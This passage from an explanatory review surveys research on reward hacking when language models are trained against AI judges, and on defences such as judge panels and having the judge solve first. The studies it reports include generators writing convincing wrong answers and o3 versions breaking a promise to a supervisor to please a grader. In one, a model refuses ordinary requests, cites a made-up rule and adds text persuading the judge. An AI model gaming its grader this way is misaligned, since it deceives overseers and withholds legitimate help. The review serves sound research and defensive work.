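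All 12 cases occurred on hard problems. The training method compares each reward with the rest of its group, so an accepted answer counts for about 2.5 if the judge rejects the other seven in its group, but only about 0.5 if it also accepts five others. An empty answer is therefore reinforced most strongly when the generator produces few correct answers. Lyu and colleagues had taught the generator to write the empty answers before training began. Three control runs without that preparation showed no exploitation within 300 steps, so the experiment predicts which error comes first but doesn't predict how often one emerges in ordinary training.

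Subtler errors can spread along with real improvement. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus to a judge's score for answers with one known feature, such as certain words or praise of the answer itself. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction following and on health questions, with four different bonuses for each. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

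The model generally learned to exploit the bonus sooner when answers with the rewarded feature also tended to be good. Training for quality then makes the feature more common, so the bonus rewards it more often. Once exploitation began, the total reward kept rising while the score without the bonus levelled off or fell. The worst result came from rewarding self-praise on health questions. That model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus.

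### Essays that improve only according to the judge

Judge and human scores can also diverge without any change to the model's weights. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model both edit and judge 23 college application essays written by people, with separate experiments for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 and suggested changes, the editor rewrote it, and the process repeated five times. Three human annotators rated each version using the same criteria, without seeing the earlier ones.

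With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings, which fell in the last revision. Human annotators and the judge both saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the human ratings stopped rising after one revision or fell in the last few. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and the human ratings of its later versions rose.

Pan and colleagues tested how the inflation depended on context by showing the editor and the judge each either one or three earlier rounds of the exchange. When both saw the same number of rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human ratings, and more so with three rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers, the difference between judge and human scores was no longer statistically significant. Scores from a second GPT-3.5 judge, which saw each essay without the history, stayed close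 to the human ratings.

So the finished essays didn't mislead a fresh copy of the model, and the inflation came largely from the conversation leading up to them. A training loop usually avoids this problem because the judge reads each answer in a new conversation. But revision can also store an exploit in reused text, such as a prompt. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automatic prompt change that made the output adopt the judge's preferred vocabulary. The share of outputs that passed the judge's reasoning check rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects.

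### A self-judging loop with a hidden answer check

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) ran a self-judging loop on school mathematics and checked throughout whether the judge's verdicts were correct. In each round, Qwen3-4B answered each of 128 GSM8K training questions four times, giving a final answer and a short explanation each time. The same model then scored each response between 0 and 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. Zhou then used DPO to train the model on pairs of accepted and rejected responses to the same question.

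A program compared the final answers with the answer key, but neither the judge nor the training software ever saw the result. Zhou measured the effect on all 1,319 questions of the separate GSM8K test set:

| | Before self-training | After self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Correct answers | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepts | 65.1% | 90.6% |
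| Discrimination (D) | 0.313 | 0.059 |

The first two rows show post-training averages over three runs, and the last two come from the run with the mildest effect. In a smaller test with five rounds, acceptance stayed near 90% and accuracy barely changed.

At the start, D was well above zero, which should be enough for slow improvement if the judge's errors were random. The preference pairs suggest why it wasn't enough here. The untrained judge accepted about 96% of correct answers and 65% of wrong ones. If every question were like the average, only about 27% of the pairs would have favoured a correct answer over a wrong one. In about 70%, both answers would have been wrong, and training on those pairs rewards the generator for whatever makes the judge accept one wrong answer and reject another.

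To find out whether the answers or the judge had changed, Zhou used the original, untrained judge to score the new answers. On a sample of 128 questions, its false-positive rate rose from 65% on the old answers to 89% on the new ones. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it rose from 44% to 93%. The judge was the same, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. They had tidy layouts and faulty arithmetic. They were also shorter on average, so the judge's bias toward long answers doesn't explain the result.

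The judge was supposed to be strict and solve each problem itself, but it was also supposed to return only two scores and an explanation, and a 256-token limit left it little room to work through the problem. Zhou also tested other judges, panels, and judges that had to commit to their own answer first. Only requiring the judge to commit first removed nearly all of the false positives.

### How far acceptance can exceed accuracy

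Write a for the generator's accuracy, T for the judge's true-positive rate and F for its false-positive rate. The judge accepts a share aT + (1 − a)F of all answers. Subtracting a gives the amount by which acceptance exceeds accuracy:

$$\text{acceptance} - a = (1-a)F - a(1-T)$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. F can't exceed 1 and the second term can't be negative, so the difference is at most 1 − a. In Zhou's experiment, the difference rose from 0.51 to about 0.74, close to its maximum of 0.80.

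The ceiling on how far the acceptance rate can rise above the generator's accuracy is just arithmetic, since a judge can't accept more than all of the answers. If a generator is right 95% of the time, the difference can be at most 5 points, however bad the judge is. Zhou calls the ceiling falsifiable because the tests calculate it from the accuracy before training. That calculated ceiling could be exceeded if training made the generator less accurate, which would raise the true ceiling. The formula is mainly useful for showing where a large difference is possible.

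The largest effects came from a generator whose accuracy Zhou kept low by turning off Qwen3's reasoning. With reasoning on, the 4B model answered 84% of a related set of mathematics problems correctly. After self-training in a single run, acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 0.086. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions on which the model was already 89% accurate, acceptance stayed slightly below accuracy.

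But the judge can work poorly even when the difference is small. In the run with reasoning, it still accepted 54% of wrong answers after self-training. Few wrong answers were left, so this hardly affected the total, but those are the ones later rounds would need to correct.

The effect also varied between models and between runs. It was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, which started with a false-positive rate of only 13%. Zhou ran the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B, changing only the random seed. Acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two. The exploits also differed between models. The affected Gemma models wrote longer answers, many of which reached the length limit, whereas the affected Qwen models had written shorter ones.

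When Zhou rewarded exact correctness instead of the judge's approval, the gap between acceptance and accuracy no longer widened. This shows that the judge's verdicts, not DPO, caused the inflation. But accuracy rose by only 3 points even with perfect labels, so there was little to learn from this small training set. The rise in false positives is therefore a stronger result than the flat accuracy in the self-judging runs, which is only weak evidence that a self-judge prevents learning.

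### Choosing among sixteen programs

Zhou found the same pattern in programming without training the generator. Qwen3-1.7B, this time with reasoning, wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems. The same model judged the programs, the software chose one that the model had accepted, and hidden unit tests showed whether that program worked.

With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate exceeded the share of programs that passed the tests by 20 percentage points. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 58.8 points. The judge accepted nearly nine in ten of the chosen programs, but only 29% passed the tests, up from 27% with one program per problem.

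This is surprising because, in a separate measurement on the same problems, the judge accepted about 88% of correct programs but only 45% of wrong ones. If those rates held on every problem, filtering would have raised the share of working programs from 30% to about 46%. The judge was probably better at telling easy problems from hard ones than at telling good attempts from bad ones at the same problem, as may have happened with the logic puzzles.

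### Where self-reward has worked

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning, with a frozen copy of the model as judge. They report gains measured with independent checks. The judge saw only the final answer, not the working, so the generator produced less text that could sway it.

They tried four prompts for the judge on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. With the most explicit prompt, the generator improved by about 20% over its starting level, as much as when a program checked the answers. With the other three, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers early in training, but the generator later learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted. Zhou proposes ranking the risk of reward hacking by multiplying the initial false-positive rate by the share of wrong answers. That measure would have been of little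 use as a warning here, because the false positives appeared only after the generator had changed.

Simonds and colleagues next tested integration, where finding an answer is usually harder than checking one. On a set of simple problems, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of correct ones. The generator started at 54% accuracy, not counting formatting mistakes, so by the identity above, the judge's acceptance rate almost equaled the generator's accuracy. In Zhou's experiment, the two started about 50 percentage points apart. The false-positive rate also rose gradually during training on integrals, but the generator kept improving.

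They then let the model invent its own practice problems from variants of questions in the MIT Integration Bee, a student competition. It reached 43% on the competition's qualifying exam, which they report as an 8% improvement, and then levelled off. They suspect the frozen judge limited further progress. The exam has only 20 problems, so a gain of this size is uncertain. In another experiment, GPT-4o, which scored 42% on the exam, judged a stronger generator. Even so, the generator rose from 50% to 67% and was still improving when the experiment ended.

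The two sets of results are compatible. Self-reward worked when the judge could check an answer more easily than the generator could find it, and when the judge accepted few wrong answers at first. Even then, whether the gains lasted depended on the wording of the judge's prompt. Both conditions are hard to confirm for essays or advice, where no program can measure the judge's false-positive rate.

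### Stronger judges and judges that reason

A better judge reduces reward hacking on open-ended tasks too. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B) checking each answer against a list of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they counted the criteria that the judge newly marked as met but all three models on a stronger reference panel rejected.

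On medical questions, the panel initially rejected 39% of the criteria newly credited by the weak judge, and 65% by the end. On science questions, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as giving full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion. The weak judge's pattern on medical questions also held with larger generators of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

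Accurate checking was still not enough to improve the answers overall. Strong judges preferred the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B to the untrained one when they used the list of criteria, but they preferred the untrained model when they compared whole answers without the list. The trained model covered more of the listed points, but its answers were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The list mostly rewarded including specific content, so the trained model could score highly even if the judge made no errors.

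Judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score might be harder to mislead. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested this using GPT-OSS-120B's scores as a stand-in for true quality. They used these scores to train Qwen3 judges of different sizes, some that reasoned first and some that scored directly, and then trained three small generators against these judges.

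Every judge that scored answers without reasoning first led to reward hacking. The generators ended up with nearly perfect scores from the training judge, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges delayed the fall and raised the peak before it, but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, both scores kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps, so the scores alone showed no sign of reward hacking.

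When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the Llama-3.1-8B model trained against the 4B reasoning judge had largely stopped doing what users asked. It refused ordinary requests, cited a made-up rule against them, and added text telling the judge that refusing was correct. GPT-OSS-120B gave these answers high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against such answers. GPT-4.1, which was not used in the training, preferred them to a Gemini model's answers about 90% of the time on a creative writing benchmark.

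Comparing answers directly did not prevent this either. A Llama model trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers used a similar strategy and scored about as well as OpenAI's o3 on the same benchmark.

An ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference between these judges. On a fixed set of answers, the 8B reasoning judge's agreement with GPT-OSS-120B was 89.3 out of 100, and that of a 14B judge that scored directly from a list of criteria was 89.7. Yet only training against the direct scorer led to the usual fall in the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave. The reasoning judges had also learned from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues left out that step, training against reasoning judges led to the usual reward hacking too. This suggests that the judges had copied GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so whatever misled them also misled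 GPT-OSS-120B. A stronger AI's scores are therefore not a safe measure of true quality when that AI has helped to train the judge.

### Learning what the grader rewards

In most of these experiments, the generator happens to write an answer that the judge overrates, and the update makes similar answers more likely. This requires no knowledge of the judge. A model could also learn to work out what its grader rewards and act on that belief, which Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Instead of repeating what worked before, a reward-seeking model could change its behaviour as soon as it learned that the grader rewards something else, before receiving any new reward. It can also look well behaved while the grader rewards what the developers want.

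Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used this difference to measure reward-seeking. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders wanted the task finished at any cost. If a model acts only on what its developers want, it should follow the leaders in both cases.

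They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish a programming task. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

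The pattern also appeared in harmless programming style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Later versions followed the grader's supposed preference more strongly on average across 14 sets of tasks, though the increase was clear on some tasks and weak or uncertain on others. Their responses to conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and company leaders, changed much less. The documents may also have influenced the models in ways that didn't depend on their beliefs, but Højmark and colleagues tested several such explanations and none accounted for the trend.

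Reward hacking and reward-seeking seem to be connected. On one style choice, the preferences attributed to the grader shifted GPT-OSS-120B's behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points for the original model and 15 for the version trained to cheat. But a model can learn one narrow trick without responding to its grader's preferences more generally, so neither behaviour proves the other.

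In repeated training, the distinction affects what happens after developers correct a judge's error. A generator that had found the error by chance would have to find another the same way, while a reward-seeking generator could use information about the new judge to search for one. That information might be especially good if the same model is both generator and judge, but Højmark and colleagues did not study self-judging loops.

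## Making the judge's errors independent

Training reinforces a wrong answer only if the judge accepts it, so a natural defence is to use a judge that makes different mistakes from the generator. Developers usually try a model from another family, a larger model or a panel of several models. All of these help on ordinary answers, but they help much less once the generator has trained against the judge. Having the judge solve the problem before it grades the answer has worked far better, though so far mainly on problems where a program can check whether two answers match.

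### Other families and larger judges

Lu and colleagues found that filtering helps most when the judge comes from a different model family than the generator, and Song and colleagues found that it helps more with a larger judge. In both comparisons, the generators had not trained on the judges' verdicts. Zhou studied what happens after such training. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems before and after training on its own verdicts, and other models that had taken no part in the training judged both sets of answers.

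| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | After | Discrimination, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator) | 65% | 91% | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 0.38 | 0.17 |

The other judges also accepted more of the wrong answers that Qwen3-4B had learned to write while judging itself. Llama's false-positive rate rose least, by 9 points, compared with 25 for the generator's own. But Llama also accepted fewer correct answers (65%, down from 75%), so its discrimination ended almost as low as the rest. The 14B model kept the most discrimination but still accepted three in four wrong answers.

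Using a judge from another model family from the start helped somewhat. When Zhou trained the Qwen generator on Llama's verdicts, acceptance ended up 40 points above accuracy, compared with 61 points for the self-judge on the same 128 questions.

A stronger judge can make fewer errors but still make the same kinds. Mahmoud and colleagues found that in their medical and science experiments, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both models. They conclude that the weakness lies in checking answers against a list, not in one particular model.

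### How many judges a panel is worth

A panel can average its members' scores, so that one judge's mistake counts for less. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this helps when the mistakes are correlated. Suppose J judges score an answer, each judge's error has variance σ², and the errors of two judges have an average correlation of r. The variance of the average error is then

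$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,r\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\,r}$$

J_eff, the effective number of judges, is the number of independent judges whose average would be as accurate as the panel's. As the panel grows, the 1/J term shrinks toward zero but the term with r does not. At r = 0.35, three judges count as about 1.8 independent judges and ten as about 2.4, and no panel can count as more than 1/0.35, or about 2.9.

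These figures describe a typical answer, but training favours the highest-scoring answers, where overestimates gather. If errors are normally distributed with variance v, the chance that one answer's error exceeds t is at most exp(−t²/2v). Among K answers, the chance that any error exceeds t is at most K times as large, and this product drops below one only when t is above √(2v log K). Afrin and Shihab prove a matching limit on the average. If software picks the highest-scoring of K answers, the panel overestimates the chosen answer by an average of at most

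$$\sqrt{2\,v\log K}$$

where v is the variance of the panel's average error. The full formula also has a constant for each prompt, which doesn't affect which answer wins. The chosen answer can be worse than the best of the K answers by at most twice this amount on average. With r = 0.35 and errors that have a standard deviation of one point, the limits on overestimation are:

| Judges | Effective number | Best of 16 answers | Best of 256 answers |
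|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.35 points | 3.33 points |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.77 points | 2.51 points |
| 10 | 2.4 | 1.52 points | 2.15 points |
| Unlimited | 2.9 | 1.39 points | 1.97 points |

Adding judges lowers the limit, but searching through more answers raises it. For example, three judges choosing among 256 answers have a higher limit than one judge choosing among 16. Actual overestimates are usually smaller than the limit. In the earlier example of picking the best of 16 answers, one judge's error added 1.25 points to the winner's score. Under the same assumptions, the average error of three judges would add about 0.8 points, and that of an unlimited number of judges about 0.5.

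Afrin and Shihab also tested panels on 120 school mathematics problems, with 32 answers to each from a very small generator. A panel of five judges picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average, and it overestimated its choices less. But it picked a correct answer for only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Alternatives to averaging the judges' scores, such as taking the lowest or giving some judges more weight, were not clearly better.

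The theorem allows the generator's outputs to depend on earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors still satisfy the assumptions they met at the start. Afrin and Shihab note that this condition can fail when the generator is being updated, so the theorem doesn't cover repeated training in general.

### Nine judges with about two votes

The value of 0.35 is realistic, perhaps a little low. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 sentence pairs, the majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones.

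If the nine models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been about 94% accurate. The actual vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. All nine models gave the same answer on 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong for 9.1% of them. With independent errors, only about 0.02% of unanimous answers would have been wrong.

Choosing models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between judges' errors, which averaged 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each family, the remaining seven judges were equivalent to 1.93 independent judges. Asking the models to reason in writing first raised the average correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

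People disagree about many of these sentence pairs, so the task may exaggerate the problem. But even on pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges counted as only 2.67. Kohli also ran a test closer to preference training, in which the models chose the better of two answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. The panel counted as 1.99 judges and was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for the best single model. But a developer needs labelled answers to identify that model, so a panel may still be the safer choice without them.

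### Errors that the scores cannot reveal

Developers sometimes treat disagreement within a panel as a warning and agreement as a sign of safety. Afrin and Shihab show why agreement is weak evidence. If the judges are equally generous overall, the expected spread of their scores around the panel's average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-r)$$

This spread and the variance of the average error always add up to σ². For three judges at r = 0.35, the spread is 0.43σ² and the variance of the average error is 0.57σ². If r rises to 0.8, the spread falls to 0.13σ² and the variance rises to 0.87σ², so the judges agree more closely even though their average is less accurate.

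They also prove that no calculation on the scores can detect an error that all the judges share. Write judge j's score for an answer as

$$s_j(y)=u(y)+b_j+e_j(y)$$

where u is true quality, b_j is judge j's general leniency on that prompt, and e_j is the error on that particular answer. Now take any quantity h(y) that averages zero over the generator's answers. If true quality were u + h and every judge's error were e_j − h, all the scores would be exactly the same.

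Suppose three judges give one answer 7, 8 and 8, and another answer 5, 5 and 6. The first answer may be better and the judges roughly right, or it may be worse but have a confident tone that adds four points to every judge's score. The scores are the same in both cases, so any average, ranking or measure of disagreement calculated from them is too. To tell the cases apart, developers need an external check or an extra assumption about how the judges go wrong.

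A stronger AI judge can only partly replace such a check. If developers measure the panel's errors against that judge's scores, any mistake in those scores looks like a mistake shared by the whole panel. Afrin and Shihab show that two reference judges can correct for this, but only if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. The two judges they used came from different families and had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to rank answers in opposite orders.

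### Training against the whole panel

A panel can be stricter than any of its members if it accepts an answer only when every judge does. Zhou combined Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges this way on the school mathematics answers. Before training, they unanimously accepted 44% of wrong answers. After Qwen3-4B had trained on its own verdicts alone, they accepted an average of 65% over three runs. The lowest rate was 55%, which is barely stricter than Llama by itself.

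Most of that failure comes from the high error rates of the individual judges. If their errors had been independent, the panel would still have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers. Training also seems to have produced errors that all three families shared. On 117 questions, all three judges accepted the new wrong answer though none had accepted the old answer.

Zhou then used the unanimous verdict as the training reward, and the share of wrong answers the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%. Discrimination fell from 0.36 to 0.06, and accuracy didn't change. A Qwen3-14B judge not used in this training accepted 85% of the wrong answers afterwards, up from 56% before. It accepted 77% after training with ordinary self-judging. An answer can't pass the panel by exploiting a weakness that only one judge has, so training favours answers that convince all three.

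A simplified model shows why changing the voting rule doesn't help. Assume that each judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks, and that the judges largely agree on what looks plausible. If each of three judges accepts a certain wrong answer 60% of the time, the panel accepts it 22% of the time when the vote must be unanimous and 65% when a majority is enough. If training makes the answer more plausible, so that each judge accepts it 95% of the time, those rates rise to 86% and 99%. Zhou proves that the same happens under every rule in which an extra vote in favour can never turn acceptance into rejection. The proof assumes that the judges share a sense of what is plausible, so it doesn't apply to a judge that checks answers another way, such as by running a program.

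Combining judgements worked better in tests without training. Song and colleagues had Qwen-2 models verify their own answers in three ways. For the 7B model, filtering answers by the probability of the word "Correct" raised accuracy by 4.7 points, filtering by a written yes-or-no verdict raised it by 2.4, and filtering by a written score raised it by 2.0. Keeping only answers that passed all three raised it by 5.5. For the 72B model, the best single method added 2.5 points and the combination added 3.7. The combination didn't help the 0.5B model, whose written verdicts contained almost no useful information.

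Zhou's programming test fits this pattern. A panel of three judges accepted 16% of an untrained generator's wrong programs, while the strictest judge alone accepted 26%. Panels therefore seem useful for filtering answers that nobody has optimised to pass them, but much less reliable as the reward in a long training run.

### Solving the problem before grading

Telling a judge to solve the problem itself isn't enough. Zhou instructed the judge to work out the answer and to reject the candidate if uncertain, yet it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers written after self-training, compared with about 89% under the ordinary prompt.

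The false-positive rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write its own answer before comparing. The candidate answer stayed in view, but the judge could accept it only if it matched the judge's own. The judge wrote the correct answer 97% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B improved in the same way, with discrimination rising from 0.08 to 0.91.

Zhou also tried blind solving, where the judge solves the problem without seeing the candidate answer and software compares the two answers. On the full test set, Qwen3-4B then accepted 97% of correct answers and about 1% of wrong ones, both before and after the generator's self-training. So the model could already solve these problems, but it tended to accept a finished answer when shown one.

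The improvement has a simple mathematical basis. If the judge finds its own answer without being influenced by the candidate, it can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate F therefore can't be higher than its own error rate:

$$F \le 1-s$$

Here s is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the generator got wrong. At 93% accuracy, the ceiling on the share of wrong answers accepted is 7%. The formula can also be used to test independence. A judge that solves 93% of the problems but accepts 71.9% of wrong answers can't be working independently of the candidates, even if it was instructed to.

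On a single question with one correct answer, an independent judge accepts a correct candidate with probability s. Subtracting the ceiling on F gives

$$D \ge s-(1-s) = 2s-1$$

A judge that solves a question more than half the time therefore has positive discrimination on it. By Rad and colleagues' threshold, training should then improve the generator.

Below one half, this guarantee no longer holds, and shared errors can do harm again. In the earlier example, the judge with the generator's weights solved its question only 35% of the time. Its false-positive rate of about 42% was well below the ceiling of 65%, but its discrimination was still −0.07. A judge that solves the question blind isn't influenced by the candidate, but it can still make the same mistakes as the generator. If it is the same model running under the same conditions, blind solving is just another confidence reward.

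Zhou's judge avoided this because it was a much better solver than the generator. The generator, with its reasoning switched off, solved about 20% of the problems, while the same model solved 93% as a judge. In a second experiment, with a Gemma generator, the solving judge could reason and use up to 2,048 tokens, while the ordinary judge was limited to 256, so some of the improvement may come from the additional reasoning. Most self-training loops lack this advantage because developers normally let the generator reason too.

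### Judges that cannot solve the problem

A weak judge gets worse when it commits to its own answer first. Zhou tested this on the earlier task of choosing among 16 programs. With Qwen3-1.7B as the judge, the acceptance rate exceeded the true success rate by 59 points under ordinary judging and by 64 points when the judge first sketched its own solution. Most of its sketches were wrong. For the 8B model, sketching first reduced the gap from 38 to 23 points, and the 14B model did no better than the 8B one.

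The remaining 23 points show how much the method depends on answers that software can match. Software can check whether two integers match, but two correct programs can look completely different, so the judge still has to decide whether its own sketch agrees with the candidate. Having the judge write a complete program instead of a sketch changed the results very little.

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, found a similar dependence on the judge's ability. They had 11 models answer questions, then gave each model its own answer as the reference for grading other models' answers. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, this improved grading only for models that got more than about half of the questions right. That agrees with the 2s − 1 formula, though Lin and colleagues warn that the threshold will vary between datasets.

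Lin and colleagues also found that the reference strengthened the correlation between whether a model could answer a question and whether it graded other answers to it correctly. The correlation was weak with ordinary prompts and rose by an average of 0.35 with the reference. This makes it easier to choose a judge, because accuracy on the task becomes a good guide to grading ability. It also means that a judge with a wrong reference may reject a correct answer. They didn't test direct comparisons of two answers, which many training loops use.

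Self-training is attractive partly because checking an answer can be easier than finding it, as with the integrals that Simonds and colleagues used. Blind solving loses this advantage because the judge must find the answer itself. If the judge solves a question 5% of the time, it rejects a correct solution 95% of the time, even one it could have verified in a few steps. The generator can still learn something from the rare acceptances, but a judge that never solves a question can't reward a correct answer to it.

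### An honest reward with flat accuracy

Zhou also used blind solving as the training reward for Qwen3-4B. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and its discrimination stayed between 0.91 and 0.95. In the Gemma experiment, with Qwen3-4B as the solver, the reward accepted about 0.5% of wrong answers both before and after training. When Gemma judged its own answers in the ordinary way, its false-positive rate rose from 54% to between 75% and 82% in the runs where reward hacking appeared.

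An honest judge prevented the inflated scores, but the generators hardly got better at mathematics. Qwen's accuracy stayed about the same, and Gemma's fell from 19.4% to 17.7% in the one run that Zhou checked on the full test set.

Even the true answer key raised accuracy by only 3 points in such short training, so this result doesn't show that blind solving gives a poor training signal. We don't yet know whether the method can keep improving the model over many rounds, including on questions the judge often gets wrong.

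### Committing to criteria for open-ended work

An essay has no final answer to match, so Zhou suggests that judges of open-ended work could commit to a rubric, a list of grading criteria, before they read the answers, but leaves this to future research. Several recent systems use parts of this method.

In *EvoRubric* (2026), one model learns both to answer requests and to write the criteria for grading answers. A frozen grader applies the criteria, and a frozen copy of the original model checks them. The frozen parts can't drift during training. But the copy that checks the criteria has the generator's original weights, so it probably shares many of the generator's blind spots.

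*Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks via Rubric-based Self-play on Pre-training Text* (2026) gives its rubric writer outside information, in the form of a piece of knowledge and a reference answer. The rubric writer then produces one to five weighted criteria. It sees the candidate answers first, so a polished candidate could lead it to reward whatever that candidate contains. The reference answer limits this risk, at least for the points it covers.

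Criteria chosen in advance could still be incomplete. In the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied, 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. During training with the strong judge on medical questions, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 52% to 50%. This may help explain why strong judges preferred the untrained model when they compared whole answers without the rubrics.

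It is also hard to tell whether any of these methods works, because experiments on open-ended tasks usually measure success with another AI judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks the generator every 20 steps with a stronger judge from a different model family and records how often the training judge credits criteria that the stronger judge rejects. This can reveal errors specific to the training judge, but not those both judges share. The paper acknowledges that the stronger judge is not ground truth.

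Mahmoud and colleagues compared each of their three reference judges with human graders in medicine and science. The judges scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on a measure of agreement, within the range that human graders reach with each other. These scores don't rule out errors that the reference judges share with the training judges.

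## Keeping the judge accurate as the generator changes

A judge that commits to its own answer before grading can stay accurate during training, but so far mainly on tasks where software can check whether two answers match. On other tasks, developers have to either freeze the judge between rounds, update it on its own verdicts, or retrain it on evidence from outside the loop.

A short calculation shows how much depends on where the labels come from. Suppose the judge gives a probability p that answer A is better than answer B, and the developer retrains it on labels for pairs like this one. If a share q of the labels favours A, one training step with the usual loss changes the log-odds of p in proportion to

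$$q - p$$

A frozen judge takes no training steps. If a judge is trained on its own verdicts, the label is always A when the judge gives A more than a 50% chance of being better. A judge that wrongly gives A a 70% chance therefore moves towards certainty, just as it would if A were better. Drawing labels at random from the judge's own probabilities doesn't help, because the labels then match those probabilities on average and the average step is zero. The labels depend on which answer is better only when they come from outside the judge.

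Freezing the judge keeps its standard fixed while the generator's answers drift. If the judge updates itself, its standard can drift too, as happened in Meta-Rewarding. Outside labels tie the standard to an external reference, but they are collected on the previous generator's answers, and the next generator can move away from those during training.

### Four rounds with fresh labels

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested retraining with outside labels over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current generator, which had only 410 million parameters, wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, standing in for human raters, labelled the pairs. The researchers trained a much smaller reward model, with 70 or 160 million parameters, on these labels and then trained the generator against it for 6,000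 steps.

In the first round, the generator overoptimized badly. Once its KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200, the large model's score for the generator's answers turned negative. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive even at that divergence if the generator restarted from the original model each round. Most versions gained little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained in all of them.

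Wolf and colleagues compared training the reward model on the newest 1,000 comparisons, on all comparisons so far, and on a constant-size sample from all rounds. Training on all comparisons worked best, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. The constant-size sample did only slightly better than the newest data alone, so the amount of data seems to have mattered more than the mix of generators it came from.

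They also tried reusing the old reward models by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, none of these methods clearly beat using the newest one. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest worked almost as well as keeping all the data.

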